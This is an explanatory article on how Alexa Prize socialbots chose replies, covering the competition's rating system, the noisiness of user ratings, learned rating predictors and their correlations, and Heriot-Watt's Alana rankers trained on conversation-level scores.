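# Learned user-rating predictors as response rankers in Alexa Prize socialbots

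## How an Alexa Prize socialbot chose its reply

The Alexa Prize was a university competition that Amazon launched in 2016. Each team built a socialbot, a chatbot designed for open-ended spoken conversation, and members of the public talked to it through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 after it ended. These ratings helped determine which teams reached the final. Several teams also trained models to predict the rating, or some related judgement of quality, and used the predictions to choose the socialbot's next reply. This did not necessarily improve the conversations, because any such model makes mistakes, and a socialbot that always picks the highest-scoring reply may favour replies that the model overrates.

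### The competition

Amazon set the teams the goal of building a socialbot that could talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes about popular topics such as sport, politics and entertainment. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's overview of the first year, describes how these conversations worked. The user said "Alexa, let's chat", heard a short message about the competition, and was connected to one of the competing socialbots at random. The socialbot opened with a standard greeting and did not reveal which team had built it, to keep the ratings unbiased. The user could end the conversation at any time by saying "stop". Alexa then asked how the user felt about speaking with this socialbot again, and collected a numerical rating and any spoken comments. Many people preferred to give fractions, such as "three and a half".

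Each user rating covered a whole conversation, and users did not score individual turns. Among the 2017 finalists, the median conversation lasted 1 minute 53 seconds and had 11 turns.

In the early months, Amazon weighted the random draw toward the better-rated socialbots, because quality varied widely and it wanted users to have a decent experience. In the semifinals, it gave every socialbot equal traffic. It then chose two of the three finalists by ratings alone and the third after its own review.

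Teams also received annotations from Amazon's trained analysts, who labelled hundreds of thousands of single exchanges for correctness, coherence in context and interest. Annotations of single replies, user ratings and model predictions are distinct, although researchers have used all three as measures of "quality".

In the finals, judges rather than the public rated the socialbots. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019), a dissertation on the socialbot that won the first round, describes the procedure. One person talked to the socialbot while three judges listened, until two of the judges had pressed a stop button. The winner, the University of Washington's Sounding Board, averaged 3.17 out of 5 and lasted 10 minutes 22 seconds, about half the 20-minute target. For later rounds, Amazon Science's *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced* gives the goal as a score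 of at least 4.0 from the judges, with at least two-thirds of final-round conversations staying coherent and engaging for 20 minutes.

There were five socialbot rounds. The winners were Sounding Board in 2017, Gunrock (University of California, Davis) in 2018, Emora (Emory University) in 2019–20 (Amazon Science, *Hear from the Alexa Prize SocialBot Grand Challenge 3 winners*), Alquist (Czech Technical University) in 2021 and GauchoChat (University of California, Santa Barbara) in 2023. Amazon Science reported that no team in the fifth round met the 20-minute goal and that the $1 million grant for the first to do so was still on offer. There appears to have been no sixth round, though Amazon does not seem to have announced an end to the series. Its university competition is now called the Nova AI Challenge and does not involve conversation. Czech Technical University (2025) describes a contest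 in secure software development, and the second year, from December 2025 to October 2026, concerns software agents, according to the *Call for Proposals* on the Association for Computational Linguistics website.

### One turn, from speech to speech

Amazon's speech recogniser converted the user's words to text and sent the socialbot a list of the most likely transcriptions, with a confidence score for each word. Teams never received the audio, and in 2017 they received no information about pauses or sentence boundaries either, so two sentences spoken in one turn arrived as a single unpunctuated string. Amazon's speech synthesiser read the socialbot's text reply aloud.

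The teams built everything in between. Fang describes a common pattern. A language-understanding stage identifies what the user wants, which people or things they have named, and often whether they sound pleased. A dialogue manager tracks the conversation and plans a response, drawing on a store of facts, news and other content. A generation stage then puts the plan into words.

A socialbot could produce a reply without choosing among several. Sounding Board, for example, had a master dialogue manager that moved the conversation between "miniskills", each of which handled one kind of activity. Many other teams ran separate modules for news, facts, question answering, the weather and so on, and had several of them propose a finished reply to the same utterance. A component called the ranker then scored these candidate replies and picked the one with the highest score.

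Very different modules can cover each other's gaps, but the socialbot then has to choose among their replies on every turn. The choice is hard because an open-ended remark has many acceptable answers and no test of which one is right. In an example from Ram and colleagues, someone who asks a socialbot for its opinion of Barack Obama could reasonably hear any of hundreds of replies.

### Alana's order of selection

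In Alana, a 2017 finalist built at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, much of the choosing took place before the ranker ran. *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes the semifinal version, which had seven component bots. Persona gave scripted answers about Alana's tastes and dealt with inappropriate remarks. Eliza was modelled on the 1960s chatbot of the same name. NewsBot searched summaries of recent articles, Factbot told facts, jokes and stories, Quiz Game asked trivia questions, Weatherbot gave the forecast, and Evi passed on answers from a question-answering engine.

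Not every bot produced something on every turn. Filters then threw out candidate replies that contained profanity or consisted of a single word, along with news items that Alana had already used. From what was left, Alana chose as follows:

1. If any of five priority bots had a reply, Alana spoke it. The order among them was fixed: Quiz Game, Factbot, Weatherbot, Persona, Evi.
2. If none of them did, but NewsBot had a reply that stayed on the topic of a news story already mentioned, Alana spoke that.
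3. Otherwise the ranker scored the remaining candidate replies and Alana spoke the one with the highest score.

If nothing survived the filters, Alana fell back on a random fun fact.

So the ranker decided only some of the turns. Papaioannou and colleagues do not report how many, but their list of bots gives an idea. Take away the five priority bots and only Eliza and NewsBot are left, and NewsBot reaches the ranker only when it is not following up an earlier story. Their sample conversation points the same way. It wanders from music to Bob Dylan to cooking, and they name the bot behind each of seven replies. Five came from priority bots and one continued a news story. By the published rules, only the first news item, which Alana offered when the user asked what was happening with Dylan, could have gone to the ranker. (The team recreated this conversation on a text version of the system,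 so it is an illustration and not a count.)

The fixed rules are sensible because a user who asks about the weather wants the forecast, and the bot can choose it without a learned score. But the rules affect how to interpret any result about rankers, because a user rating covers every turn, including those the ranker never handled. Even a large improvement in the ranker's choices would be diluted in Alana's average rating.

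New content could also change a socialbot's metrics without any change to its ranker. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's overview of the second round, links two spikes in the length of the 2017 conversations to teams that had added games and quizzes to get higher ratings and longer chats. Amazon told the teams to remove the games and quizzes both times and did not permit them in 2018.

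### Kinds of ranker, and CoBot

Rankers differed in where their scores came from. A rule-based ranker uses hand-written conditions or a hand-written formula, such as one that rewards a reply for mentioning the person the user just named. A supervised ranker learns from examples of good and bad replies. The labels may come from user ratings, as with the ranker that Alana's team trained, or from existing text, where a real follow-up comment on Reddit counts as good and a randomly drawn one as bad. A reinforcement-learning ranker learns from rewards to weigh a reply's immediate effect against its effect on the rest of the conversation. MILABOT, another 2017 entry, had a ranker of this kind.

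A rating predictor is a model that estimates the user rating from the text and features of a conversation or turn. It can be used to score candidate replies directly or to provide the reward for training a reinforcement-learning ranker.

Ram and colleagues concluded from the first year that ranking mattered. They report that teams with a strong selection model made significant gains in ratings and in turns per conversation. However, the teams also differed in language understanding, content and attention to user experience (which Amazon judged to bring the largest gains for the least effort), so comparing them cannot isolate the ranker's contribution.

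For the 2018 round, Amazon gave teams a shared Python framework called CoBot, short for "conversational bot". It handled hosting, scaling and storing the state of each conversation, and included ready-made models such as a topic classifier, a detector of sensitive content and a set of turn-level evaluators that scored individual replies. New teams could get a basic socialbot running in weeks, whereas the 2017 teams had needed months. Khatri and colleagues call CoBot "non-opinionated" because teams could override its default components and kept control of their own strategies for selecting and ranking replies.

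Alexa Prize socialbots chose their replies in different ways, and learned rankers were never the standard design. Two 2018 socialbots, SlugBot and Eve, had rankers built on hand-picked features such as the length of a reply and whether the socialbot had said it before. Alana's team trained classifiers on replies that it had labelled by hand for appropriateness. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, Gabriel, Liu and colleagues found that many third-round socialbots still used rules to choose replies and topics, while DREAM used a learned selector.

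### The measures

Researchers test a rating predictor by comparing its predictions with the ratings users gave, and they usually summarize the comparison as a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line fit on the other explains, so a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation unexplained.

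Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of the numbers themselves. Suppose three users give ratings of 1, 3 and 5, and a model predicts 2.9, 3.0 and 5.0. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the predictions are in the right order, but the Pearson correlation is about 0.89 because their spacing doesn't match that of the ratings.

Neither measure shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. For example, over a thousand Amazon employees volunteered to talk to the 2017 socialbots, and Ram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the employees' ranking of the socialbots and the public's, even though the employees' average rating was 20% lower.

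Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far predictions are from the real ratings, which correlation does not. It is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and real ratings. The result is in rating points, and squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones. If the real ratings are 1, 3 and 5 and the model predicts 2, 3 and 4, the RMSE is about 0.8, although both correlations are a perfect 1. An RMSE is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baseline is a model that always guesses the average rating, whose RMSE equals the standard deviation of the ratings (their typical spread around the average).

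A ranker has to put the candidate replies for one turn in the right order. A rating predictor could do fairly well across thousands of conversations by using their length, since longer ones tend to get better ratings, and still not help choose between two replies to the same remark.

Precision at 1 (P@1), the share of test cases in which the ranker puts the good reply first, is closer to the ranker's real job. Whether a score is impressive depends on the number of candidates, since a random pick scores 50% with one good reply among two and 10% with one among ten. It also depends on who decided which reply was good. Researchers compute P@1 on stored examples, so a high score shows agreement with those labels but does not show whether users would have enjoyed the conversation more.

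A live A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a system that differ in a single respect, such as the ranker, and the team compares the average ratings. CoBot had built-in support for such tests. This design avoids the problem with comparing different teams' socialbots, which differ in many ways at once, but chance can still affect the averages. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 and each version collects 200 of them, the averages of two identical systems would often differ by 0.1 or more by chance, and only a gap approaching 0.3 would be hard to attribute to chance.

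## What a user's rating measured and how well it could be predicted

The wording of Alexa's rating question varied slightly. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's paper on how it evaluated the 2017 socialbots, quotes it as "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, who worked on Alana, quote it as "how much would you like to speak with this bot again" in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018). By 2021 it was "how interested are you in talking to this socialbot again?", according to *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (Walker, Harmon and colleagues, 2021).

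Every version of the question is about a future conversation, so it measures the user's opinion of the one that just ended only indirectly. A user might enjoy the chat but not want another, or have a poor one and still be curious enough to try again.

### Missing and noisy ratings

Shalyminov and colleagues report that fewer than half of Alana's 2017 conversations received a rating. Fang reports that users rated 43% of Sounding Board's conversations, excluding those with fewer than three user turns, most of which had started by accident. Walker and colleagues say that about 20% of users gave ratings.

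The users who gave ratings were probably not typical. Alana's logs held over 200,000 conversations with more than 5 million turns. A little over 100,000 of those conversations were rated, and they contained nearly 3 million turns. Based on these rounded figures, rated conversations averaged just under 30 turns and unrated ones about 20. A model trained on the ratings therefore learns mostly from users who stayed longer.

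Those ratings were also noisy. Venkatesh and colleagues found low agreement between users, though they give no figure. They suggest that people applied different criteria, so one user might give a socialbot 5 stars for its humour while another marked it down for its ignorance. The scale was coarse, too. In five user studies, people who talked to three socialbots often gave several of them the same score despite having a clear order of preference.

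Some of the best evidence that ratings were noisy comes from very short conversations. Athena, a socialbot from the University of California, Santa Cruz, needed about four exchanges to greet the user and ask for a name. Walker and colleagues thought conversations of fewer than five exchanges were too short to justify a rating, but users rated them anyway. The 5,000 conversations that consisted only of a greeting all got a 1, but scores for those of three or four exchanges varied widely. In one test conversation, a student said "good" when Athena asked how things were going, told Alexa to stop after Athena asked for a name, and gave the conversation a 5.

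Alexa assigned users to socialbots at random, and only about a fifth of Athena's users talked to it more than once, so a team usually didn't have enough ratings from one person to correct for that person's harshness or generosity.

Each conversation also gets only one score, however many turns and topics it covers. Walker and colleagues print parts of two Athena conversations, both 41 exchanges long. One has a lively stretch about comic books, and the user rated that conversation 5. The other, rated 1, has a stretch about films in which the user says "no" twice and then "i don't care" twice. Yet films were Athena's best topic overall by the team's estimate, and comic books were among the weaker ones. The two ratings don't show how much either stretch affected the score. Working out how much each turn contributed to a conversation's score is called the credit assignment problem.

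The team had only crude ways to estimate how good each topic was. They multiplied each conversation's rating by the number of exchanges on a topic and added up the results across all conversations, so a topic could score well simply because it came up often. They also tried giving less weight to length or more weight to long user replies. The order of topics changed little, except that hobbies rose from fifth to second when long replies counted more.

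### Ratings, length and spoken feedback

Amazon wanted conversations to be long and engaging. Alana's and Athena's teams both checked whether ratings rose with conversation length and with praise from the user, and found the following correlations.

| Pair of measures | Alana, 2017 | Athena, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and length | 0.11 | 0.134 |
| Rating and positive feedback | 0.11 | 0.068 |
| Rating and negative feedback | 0.04 | −0.074 |
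| Length and positive feedback | 0.67 | 0.216 |
| Length and negative feedback | 0.49 | 0.022 |

Feedback here means remarks users made during the conversation, such as "that was interesting" or "this is pretty boring". A correlation of 0.11 leaves almost 99% of the variation in ratings unexplained. Oddly, Alana conversations with more negative remarks had very slightly higher ratings.

Shalyminov and colleagues took the 0.67 correlation between length and positive feedback as a reason to use length as a second measure of quality, and trained a ranker on it. But they counted the turns that contained feedback, and a longer conversation has more turns in which a user can give feedback of either kind. The 0.49 correlation between length and negative feedback fits this explanation, since longer conversations shouldn't contain more complaints if length is a clean measure of enjoyment.

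Fang met the same difficulty with Sounding Board and dealt with it by calculating both the number and the share of turns of each kind. The number of turns in which users showed no interest in the content had a correlation of 0.03 with the rating, while their share of all turns had one of −0.17. For turns in which users rejected a proposed topic, the figures were 0.03 and −0.10. So the counts had hidden two signs of a bad conversation behind the weak general tendency of longer conversations to get higher ratings. (Athena's correlations between length and feedback may be lower because its team appears to have used shares.)

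A conversation can also be long because of misunderstandings. Venkatesh and colleagues recognised this, but judged the effect negligible after looking at a random sample. Alana's team found some extremely long conversations in which users kept repeating themselves. Both may be right if such cases are rare in general but common among the longest conversations.

### Why averages agree when single ratings do not

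Despite all this noise, the ratings ordered whole socialbots consistently, as their correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by Amazon's employee judges shows. The agreement is all the more remarkable because the judges had to say how coherent and engaging the conversation was, a different question from the public's. Their average was 2.4, against the public's 3.0. (Venkatesh and colleagues describe the judges instead as more than 2,000 recruited Alexa users who scored over 10,000 conversations, but they report the same results as Ram and colleagues, so both papers probably refer to the same exercise.)

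Averaging explains most of the difference between 0.93 and the tiny correlations in the table. Ratings across all 2017 socialbots had a standard deviation of 1.5. The average of n independent ratings has a typical error of 1.5 divided by the square root of n, which is 0.15 for 100 ratings and 0.015 for 10,000. Random assignment also gave each socialbot a similar mix of generous and harsh users, so differences between users largely cancelled out.

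Suppose, for example, that the socialbots' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3. Differences between socialbots would account for only 4% of the variation in single ratings (0.3² divided by 1.5²). Suppose also that two separate groups of users with the same standards rate every socialbot. With one rating per socialbot from each group, the expected correlation between the groups' average ratings is 0.04. It rises to about 0.81 with 100 ratings per socialbot and about 0.98 with 1,000, even though individual users are no more consistent.

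Averaging doesn't remove errors that users share. If nearly everyone gives a higher rating after a quiz, for instance, the average of a million ratings will still include that effect. Likewise, the judges' average was lower than the users', and more ratings from either group would not have closed the gap.

Average ratings also distinguish socialbots less reliably when the averages are close, as they later were. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues) describes Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in the third round, which averaged 3.6 at the end of the competition, within 0.1 of the highest-ranked systems. With a standard deviation of 1.4, each of two socialbots would need about 1,500 ratings before a gap of 0.1 between their averages stood out from chance.

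In 2017, measures other than the judges' scores also correlated strongly with users' average ratings. Across socialbots, Venkatesh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between the average rating and the share of replies that annotators marked as incoherent. The correlation was 0.81 for median duration and 0.73 for the number of consecutive turns on one topic. The size of a socialbot's topical vocabulary was almost unrelated to its rating (0.07).

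Socialbots whose conversations typically ran longer had clearly higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.81), but among Alana's own conversations, length was only weakly related to the rating (0.11). A better socialbot may both keep people talking and please them, while the length of any one conversation depends heavily on how much time the user has.

Amazon also combined its measures into one score per socialbot, which had a correlation of 0.66 with the average user rating. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the score included the average user rating, and several individual measures correlated more strongly with that rating.

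### Amazon's rating predictor

Predicting a single user's rating is much harder. Amazon tried it with about 60,000 of the 2017 conversations. The inputs were short word sequences from the user's and the socialbot's turns, the word overlap between a user's remark and the reply, the conversation's duration and number of turns, and the socialbot's mean response time.

Venkatesh and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees and a hierarchical LSTM. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The hierarchical LSTM is a neural network that condenses the words of each utterance, then processes the condensed utterances in order. The trees did better, with an RMSE of 1.340, a Spearman correlation of 0.352 and a Pearson correlation of 0.351. The LSTM had an RMSE of 1.392 and correlations of about 0.23. Random guessing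 had an RMSE of 2.211.

The correlation of 0.351 was certainly real, but it explains only about 12% of the variation in ratings. Ram and colleagues, who round the trees' error to 1.3, call this correlation strong. For predictions with a correlation of r, the RMSE cannot be lower than the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by √(1 − r²). With r at 0.351, the multiplier is 0.936, so the model's RMSE was at most about 6% lower than that from always guessing the average rating.

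The paper doesn't give the standard deviation of the ratings for these 60,000 conversations, but dividing 1.340 by 0.936 gives 1.43 as its highest possible value. The same calculation for the neural network also gives 1.43, which suggests that the true figure was close to that. It is a little below the 1.5 reported for all the competitors' ratings, so ratings in this subset perhaps varied slightly less. The random guesser was a poor baseline, because guessing the average every time would have scored about 1.43, not far behind either model.

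With a correlation of 0.35, the model would pick the higher-rated of two random conversations about 61% of the time. This assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, which a five-point scale can only approximate.

Some of that success may have come from recognising the socialbot. The data combined conversations with several socialbots, each with its own stock phrases, so a model could learn from the word sequences which socialbot was talking and how users generally rated it. The paper doesn't test for this. If it happened, the correlation would be lower among conversations with a single socialbot, which is the situation a team faces when improving its own.

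Amazon did not use the predictor to judge the 2017 competition but planned to develop it for possible use the following year. Venkatesh and colleagues expected more conversations and better features to produce a much better model.

### Later predictors and what moved the ratings

Learning from ratings alone was attractive because the competition supplied the ratings for free. Cervone, Tortoreto and colleagues (2018), in *Automatically Predicting User Ratings for Conversational Systems*, explored this approach for Roving Mind, another 2017 socialbot, on the grounds that existing automatic measures either matched human judgement poorly or needed expensive annotation.

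Athena's team drew on PARADISE, a 1990s method for evaluating spoken systems built for a specific task, such as reading out email or train times. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), PARADISE models user satisfaction as a weighted sum of how well the system completed the task and how much trouble the dialogue caused the user, for example through interruptions and requests for help. The weights come from fitting the sum to users' survey answers.

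A socialbot has no task to complete, and a long conversation with one may be a success, whereas a long call about train times would be a failure. Walker and colleagues therefore chose other features, including the median number of words in the user's replies, the shares of turns that contained compliments, complaints, abuse or requests to repeat, and the share of the conversation spent on each topic. Their dataset had 32,235 rated conversations of at least five exchanges. An ordinary linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.272 with the ratings. The best model, based on DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, reached 0.370.

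Fang had 68,453 rated conversations from one month in which Sounding Board's dialogue strategy stayed the same. His best model was linear and reached 0.32. The three results are similar, even though they come from different years, socialbots and methods. The last column below is derived from the share of variation that each model explained.

| Predictor | Rated conversations | Correlation with rating | Error reduction compared with guessing the average |
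|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, decision trees | about 60,000, several socialbots | 0.35 | at most 6% |
| Sounding Board, linear | 68,453 | 0.32 | about 5% |
| Athena, DistilBERT | 32,235 | 0.37 | about 7% |

It is hard to know whether better models would have helped much. If half the variation in ratings came from mood, personality and other things that leave no trace in the transcript, even a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.71. Nobody could measure the actual limit, because no two users rated the same conversation. Walker and colleagues decided that their models were too weak to fill in missing ratings, and blamed the subjectivity of the ratings. Pilot models that only had to separate scores of 1 and 2 from scores of 5 barely beat the baseline.

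They predicted conversation length far more successfully. Their best model explained 97.5% of its variation, and one that used only features available for any socialbot explained 86.2%. They concluded that length might be the more reliable measure for training.

Even if conversation length is easy to predict, it may be a poor measure of what users want. The features may also have revealed the length. The team used shares instead of counts to prevent this, but a share still carries information about the total. If comic books take up 13/41 of a conversation, then it has 41 exchanges or a multiple of 41, and a flexible model could recover the length from several such shares. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. With the general features, a linear model explained 17.9% of the variation in length, while a random forest, which can learn much more intricate rules, explained 86.2%.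 Prediction stayed good when the team removed features a few at a time, but the remaining shares would have carried the same information.

A fairer test is to predict a conversation's length from its start alone. The best model explained 28% of the variation in final length (grouped into bands of 10 exchanges) when given the first 10 exchanges, and 46% when given the first 15. These results are useful, although half of the conversations had ended by the 17th exchange.

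Fang found that the single measure that correlated most strongly with the rating was the share of turns in which the user went along with the conversation and did not react negatively (0.24). The correlation for the total number of turns was 0.15. Ratings tended to be higher when the socialbot spent more turns discussing a topic and lower when it spent a large share of turns negotiating what to talk about. Large shares of user questions and user-proposed topics were weakly associated with lower ratings. Fang suggests that users took control when they were bored, and that Sounding Board then often had no good answer or no material on the new topic.

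He also compared groups of features. Features describing what the user said and did gave a correlation of 0.32 with the rating. Those describing the socialbot's words and actions gave 0.27, and measures of the content, such as its topics and coherence, gave 0.22. Adding the last two groups to the first did not improve the result.

Such a predictor is awkward to use as a ranker because the most useful evidence is the user's reaction to a reply, which doesn't exist yet when the socialbot is choosing one. The user's earlier reactions are the same for every candidate reply, so only the weaker groups of features can distinguish the candidates.

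### Fang's scores for parts of a conversation

Fang also tried to score parts of a conversation without asking users for more ratings. He divided each conversation into subdialogues, or stretches on related topics. In the simpler of his two methods, he trained a linear model on whole conversations and applied it to each subdialogue as though it were a complete conversation. The second method used a neural network that scored each subdialogue in the context of those around it, then combined the average, highest and lowest scores to predict the conversation's rating. He trained the network to bring this prediction close to the user's actual rating, which produced the subdialogue scores as a by-product.

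To test the scores, Fang showed crowd workers 500 pairs of subdialogues and asked in which one the user might give the socialbot a higher rating. Each pair got five judgements. In half the pairs, both subdialogues came from the same conversation, and in the other half they came from different conversations on the same topic. The two subdialogues in a pair differed in length by no more than five user turns.

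For pairs from the same conversation, the linear model's preferences had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the workers' preferences, and the neural network's had a correlation of 0.34. For pairs from different conversations, the correlations fell to 0.14 and 0.21. The user's own rating of the whole conversation had a lower correlation than either model, at 0.05.

That last figure is a good measure of the credit assignment problem. Knowing that one user gave a 5 and another a 2 barely helped predict which of two passages outsiders would prefer. Models trained only on such ratings did much better because they could learn from tens of thousands of conversations which kinds of behaviour usually went with a high score. But the workers were guessing what a user would feel, and the test doesn't show that the users themselves would have agreed. Both the workers and the models could also use the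 user's reactions, which were included in the passages.

Fang found the scores helpful for diagnosing Sounding Board's faults. He averaged them by topic, by content source and by how a topic had started. "Quantum physics" scored near the bottom, and apart from news headlines Sounding Board had only three items about it. Topics scored worst when Sounding Board started them by picking up a noun the user had just said. For example, when a user remarked that the music in a film was good, Sounding Board might offer to say something interesting about music. These comparisons use averages over many passages, so they can be informative even if the score for any one passage is unreliable.

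### From ranking socialbots to ranking replies

"Predicting quality" can refer to at least four tasks: comparing whole socialbots, comparing conversations, estimating the value of a single turn, or comparing candidate replies for the same turn. A ranker has to do the last of these, and a model that does one task well may not do another well.

Median conversation duration was a good guide to a socialbot's average rating, but the length of a single conversation was a poor guide to that conversation's rating, because differences between individual conversations were no longer averaged out.

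Users rate whole conversations, which makes it hard to assign credit to individual turns. Suppose the quality of a conversation's 20 turns accounts for half the variation in ratings, with each turn contributing equally and independently. Half is generous, judging by the predictors above. Each turn then accounts for 2.5% of the variation, and even a perfect measure of its quality would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with the rating. Learning what makes a good turn from such a weak signal would take a great many conversations. Real turns also differ in importance and affect one another. One offensive reply might ruin a conversation, and a dull question might lead to a good story three turns later.

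It is easier to overlook that a model that predicts scores well for single turns may not rank rival replies well. A reply's predicted score reflects both the reply and the situation, including the user's mood and the topic. The situation is the same for every candidate reply, but it may account for most of the differences in score between turns from different conversations.

A model's predictions can correlate strongly with the true values of replies even when it ranks the replies badly. For example, a cheerful user and a bored user might each have two candidate replies, with true values of 4.2 and 4.0 for the cheerful user and 2.2 and 2.0 for the bored one. If a model predicts 4.0 and 4.1 for the first pair and 2.0 and 2.1 for the second, its correlation with the true values across all four replies is 0.99. But it picks the worse reply for both users, so its P@1 is zero.

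A model with no information about the user's mood could also have a low correlation with ratings across conversations and still rank the candidates correctly every time. So the modest correlations in this section don't establish how well the predictors would have ranked responses, and higher ones wouldn't have either. Two of Amazon's five inputs, duration and number of turns, are the same for every candidate when the bot chooses a response, and the published correlation doesn't show how much the other three contributed.

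Ratings can't directly show which candidate response is best, because each user hears only one of them and the logs don't contain the rating that user would have given if the socialbot had said something else.

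## Alana: training a ranker on conversation ratings and conversation length

Heriot-Watt's team trained rankers for Alana on ratings of whole conversations by giving every reply its conversation's score, although such a rating doesn't show which replies led to it. During 2017, Alana's ranker was first a formula with hand-set weights, then a linear model, and then a neural network. Amazon awarded the team third place that year.

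The team wanted conversation-level scores because earlier rankers had mostly judged each reply on its own, which Papaioannou and colleagues argue often favours safe but dull replies. A bland answer rarely looks wrong, but a series of them may bore the user, and a score for the whole conversation could reflect that.

### The hand-weighted formula

The hand-weighted ranker took several measurements of each candidate reply, multiplied each by a fixed weight and added up the results:

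score = 3 × named entities + 0.25 × noun phrases − 0.25 × topic divergence + 0.25 × (turn₀ + turn₁ + turn₂)

The named-entity term raises a reply's score when the reply repeats names from the user's remark, such as those of people or places. The noun-phrase term does the same for phrases such as "science fiction". Topic divergence measures how far the reply's topic is from the user's, using a statistical model that sorts words into 200 topics.

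The three turn terms bring in the recent history of the conversation, with one past utterance for each term. They all have the same form:

turn = 0.2 × question + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × sentiment − 0.24 × dullness − 0.2 × similarity − 3 × word overlap

The question reward goes to replies that ask something, which the team hoped would keep the user talking. Coherence measures how close a reply is in meaning to what the user said, and sentiment measures how positive its wording is. Dullness measures how similar it is to stock phrases such as "I don't know". The last two terms penalise a reply for resembling what the socialbot has already said, in meaning or in wording.

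The team doesn't give the range of each measurement. If they all run from 0 to 1, a matching name adds 3 points, while a question adds at most 0.15 (0.25 × 0.2, counted three times). So if a user says they loved a Tom Hanks film, a news item about Hanks buying a house would outrank a question about what they liked in the film. Even a reply that repeated an earlier one word for word would lose only about 0.8 points, and could still win by mentioning Hanks.

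Such a formula needs no training data, and its mistakes are easy to trace. But someone had to guess every weight, and the formula doesn't account for whether users liked the results.

### The linear ranker

The team first trained a ranker without ratings, using film dialogue, tweets and logs from an older chatbot called Jabberwacky. Real replies served as good examples and randomly drawn ones as bad. The ranker only learned to favour replies that resembled those sources, and it did poorly in real conversations.

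Once Alana had talked to enough users, the team retrained the ranker on Alana's own conversations. They labeled every reply in a conversation that the user had rated 4 or 5 as a positive example (+1), and every reply in a conversation rated 1 or 2 as a negative example (−1). They left out conversations rated 3.

The model was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature, adds up the weights of the features present and turns the total into a prediction of positive or negative. Its features were:

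- single words, pairs and triples of words from the reply and from the three utterances before it
- the words at the very start of the reply and of the context
- the measures of coherence and repetition from the hand-weighted formula
- the name of the bot that had proposed the reply
- combinations of these, such as a phrase in the context together with a phrase in the reply.

In a linear model, a phrase in the context adds the same amount to the score of every candidate reply, so it can't change their ranking by itself. To learn that a joke suits one remark and not another, the model needs features that combine the remark with the reply.

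The team trained the ranker on 60,000 instances collected over a month and used 7,000 more, from four days, to choose its settings. The ranker classified 69.4% of those 7,000 correctly. This accuracy is hard to judge because the team doesn't report how many of them were positive. If 60% were, a model that always guessed "positive" would have scored 60%. The figure probably also slightly overstates the ranker's accuracy on new data, since the team chose the settings that did well on these same instances.

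More importantly, the ranker could have classified many turns correctly from what the user had just said. The user's words are the same for every candidate reply, so the 69.4% doesn't show how well the ranker chose between replies.

The bot's name may have strongly affected the ranker's choices. Under the semifinal rules, the ranker mostly chose between Eliza and NewsBot. If conversations with more news tended to get better ratings, NewsBot's replies would have had an advantage regardless of their content.

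### The neural ranker

For the final, the team replaced the linear ranker with a neural network, which Shalyminov and colleagues describe in detail. The network takes a candidate reply and the three most recent turns as input. Each word is tagged with its speaker, so "music" from the user and "music" from NewsBot count as different words.

The ranker encodes each utterance with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. The same GRU encodes the reply and the context. The ranker adds the summaries of the context utterances together, which loses their order, and puts the total alongside the summary of the reply.

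A second network, the predictor, takes these numbers together with the sentiment of the reply and context, a timestamp and the names of the bots involved. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and is trained to predict the rating of the conversation that the reply came from, rescaled to the same range. The team also trained a version to predict the conversation's length.

Training reduces the average squared difference between prediction and target. If the same kind of reply occurs in two conversations with targets of 0.2 and 0.8, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.5. So the network learns roughly how well conversations went on average when similar replies appeared in similar contexts, which can differ from how much those replies helped.

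### Giving every reply the same score

The following invented conversation has six replies. The user gets some good replies, then two bad ones in a row, and stops soon afterwards. The third column gives a fair label for each reply, and the last two columns give the labels the linear ranker would have learned from if the user had rated the conversation 2 or 4.

| Reply | What happens | Fair label | If rated 2 | If rated 4 |
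|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The socialbot asks what the user would like to talk about | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | The user says dogs, and the socialbot gives a fact about dogs and asks if the user has one | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | The user has a beagle called Max, and the socialbot asks what Max likes doing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | The user says Max was ill last week, and the socialbot reads out news about a businessman called Max | −1 | −1 | +1 |
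| 5 | The user objects, and the socialbot continues with the news | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | The user asks for a new subject, and the socialbot apologises and offers films or music | +1 | −1 | +1 |

With a rating of 2, four of the six labels are wrong. A more forgiving user might have rated the same conversation 4, and then the labels on the two replies about the businessman would be wrong instead. With a rating of 3, the conversation would have been left out of training.

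In the team's slides for a talk on the neural ranker, Shalyminov and colleagues illustrate the training method with a similar case, a conversation about Bob Dylan marked with a rating of 2. Alana asks for the user's favourite singer, says who Dylan is and correctly gives his date of birth. The user says "I love him!" The method gives each of Alana's replies here the same low target.

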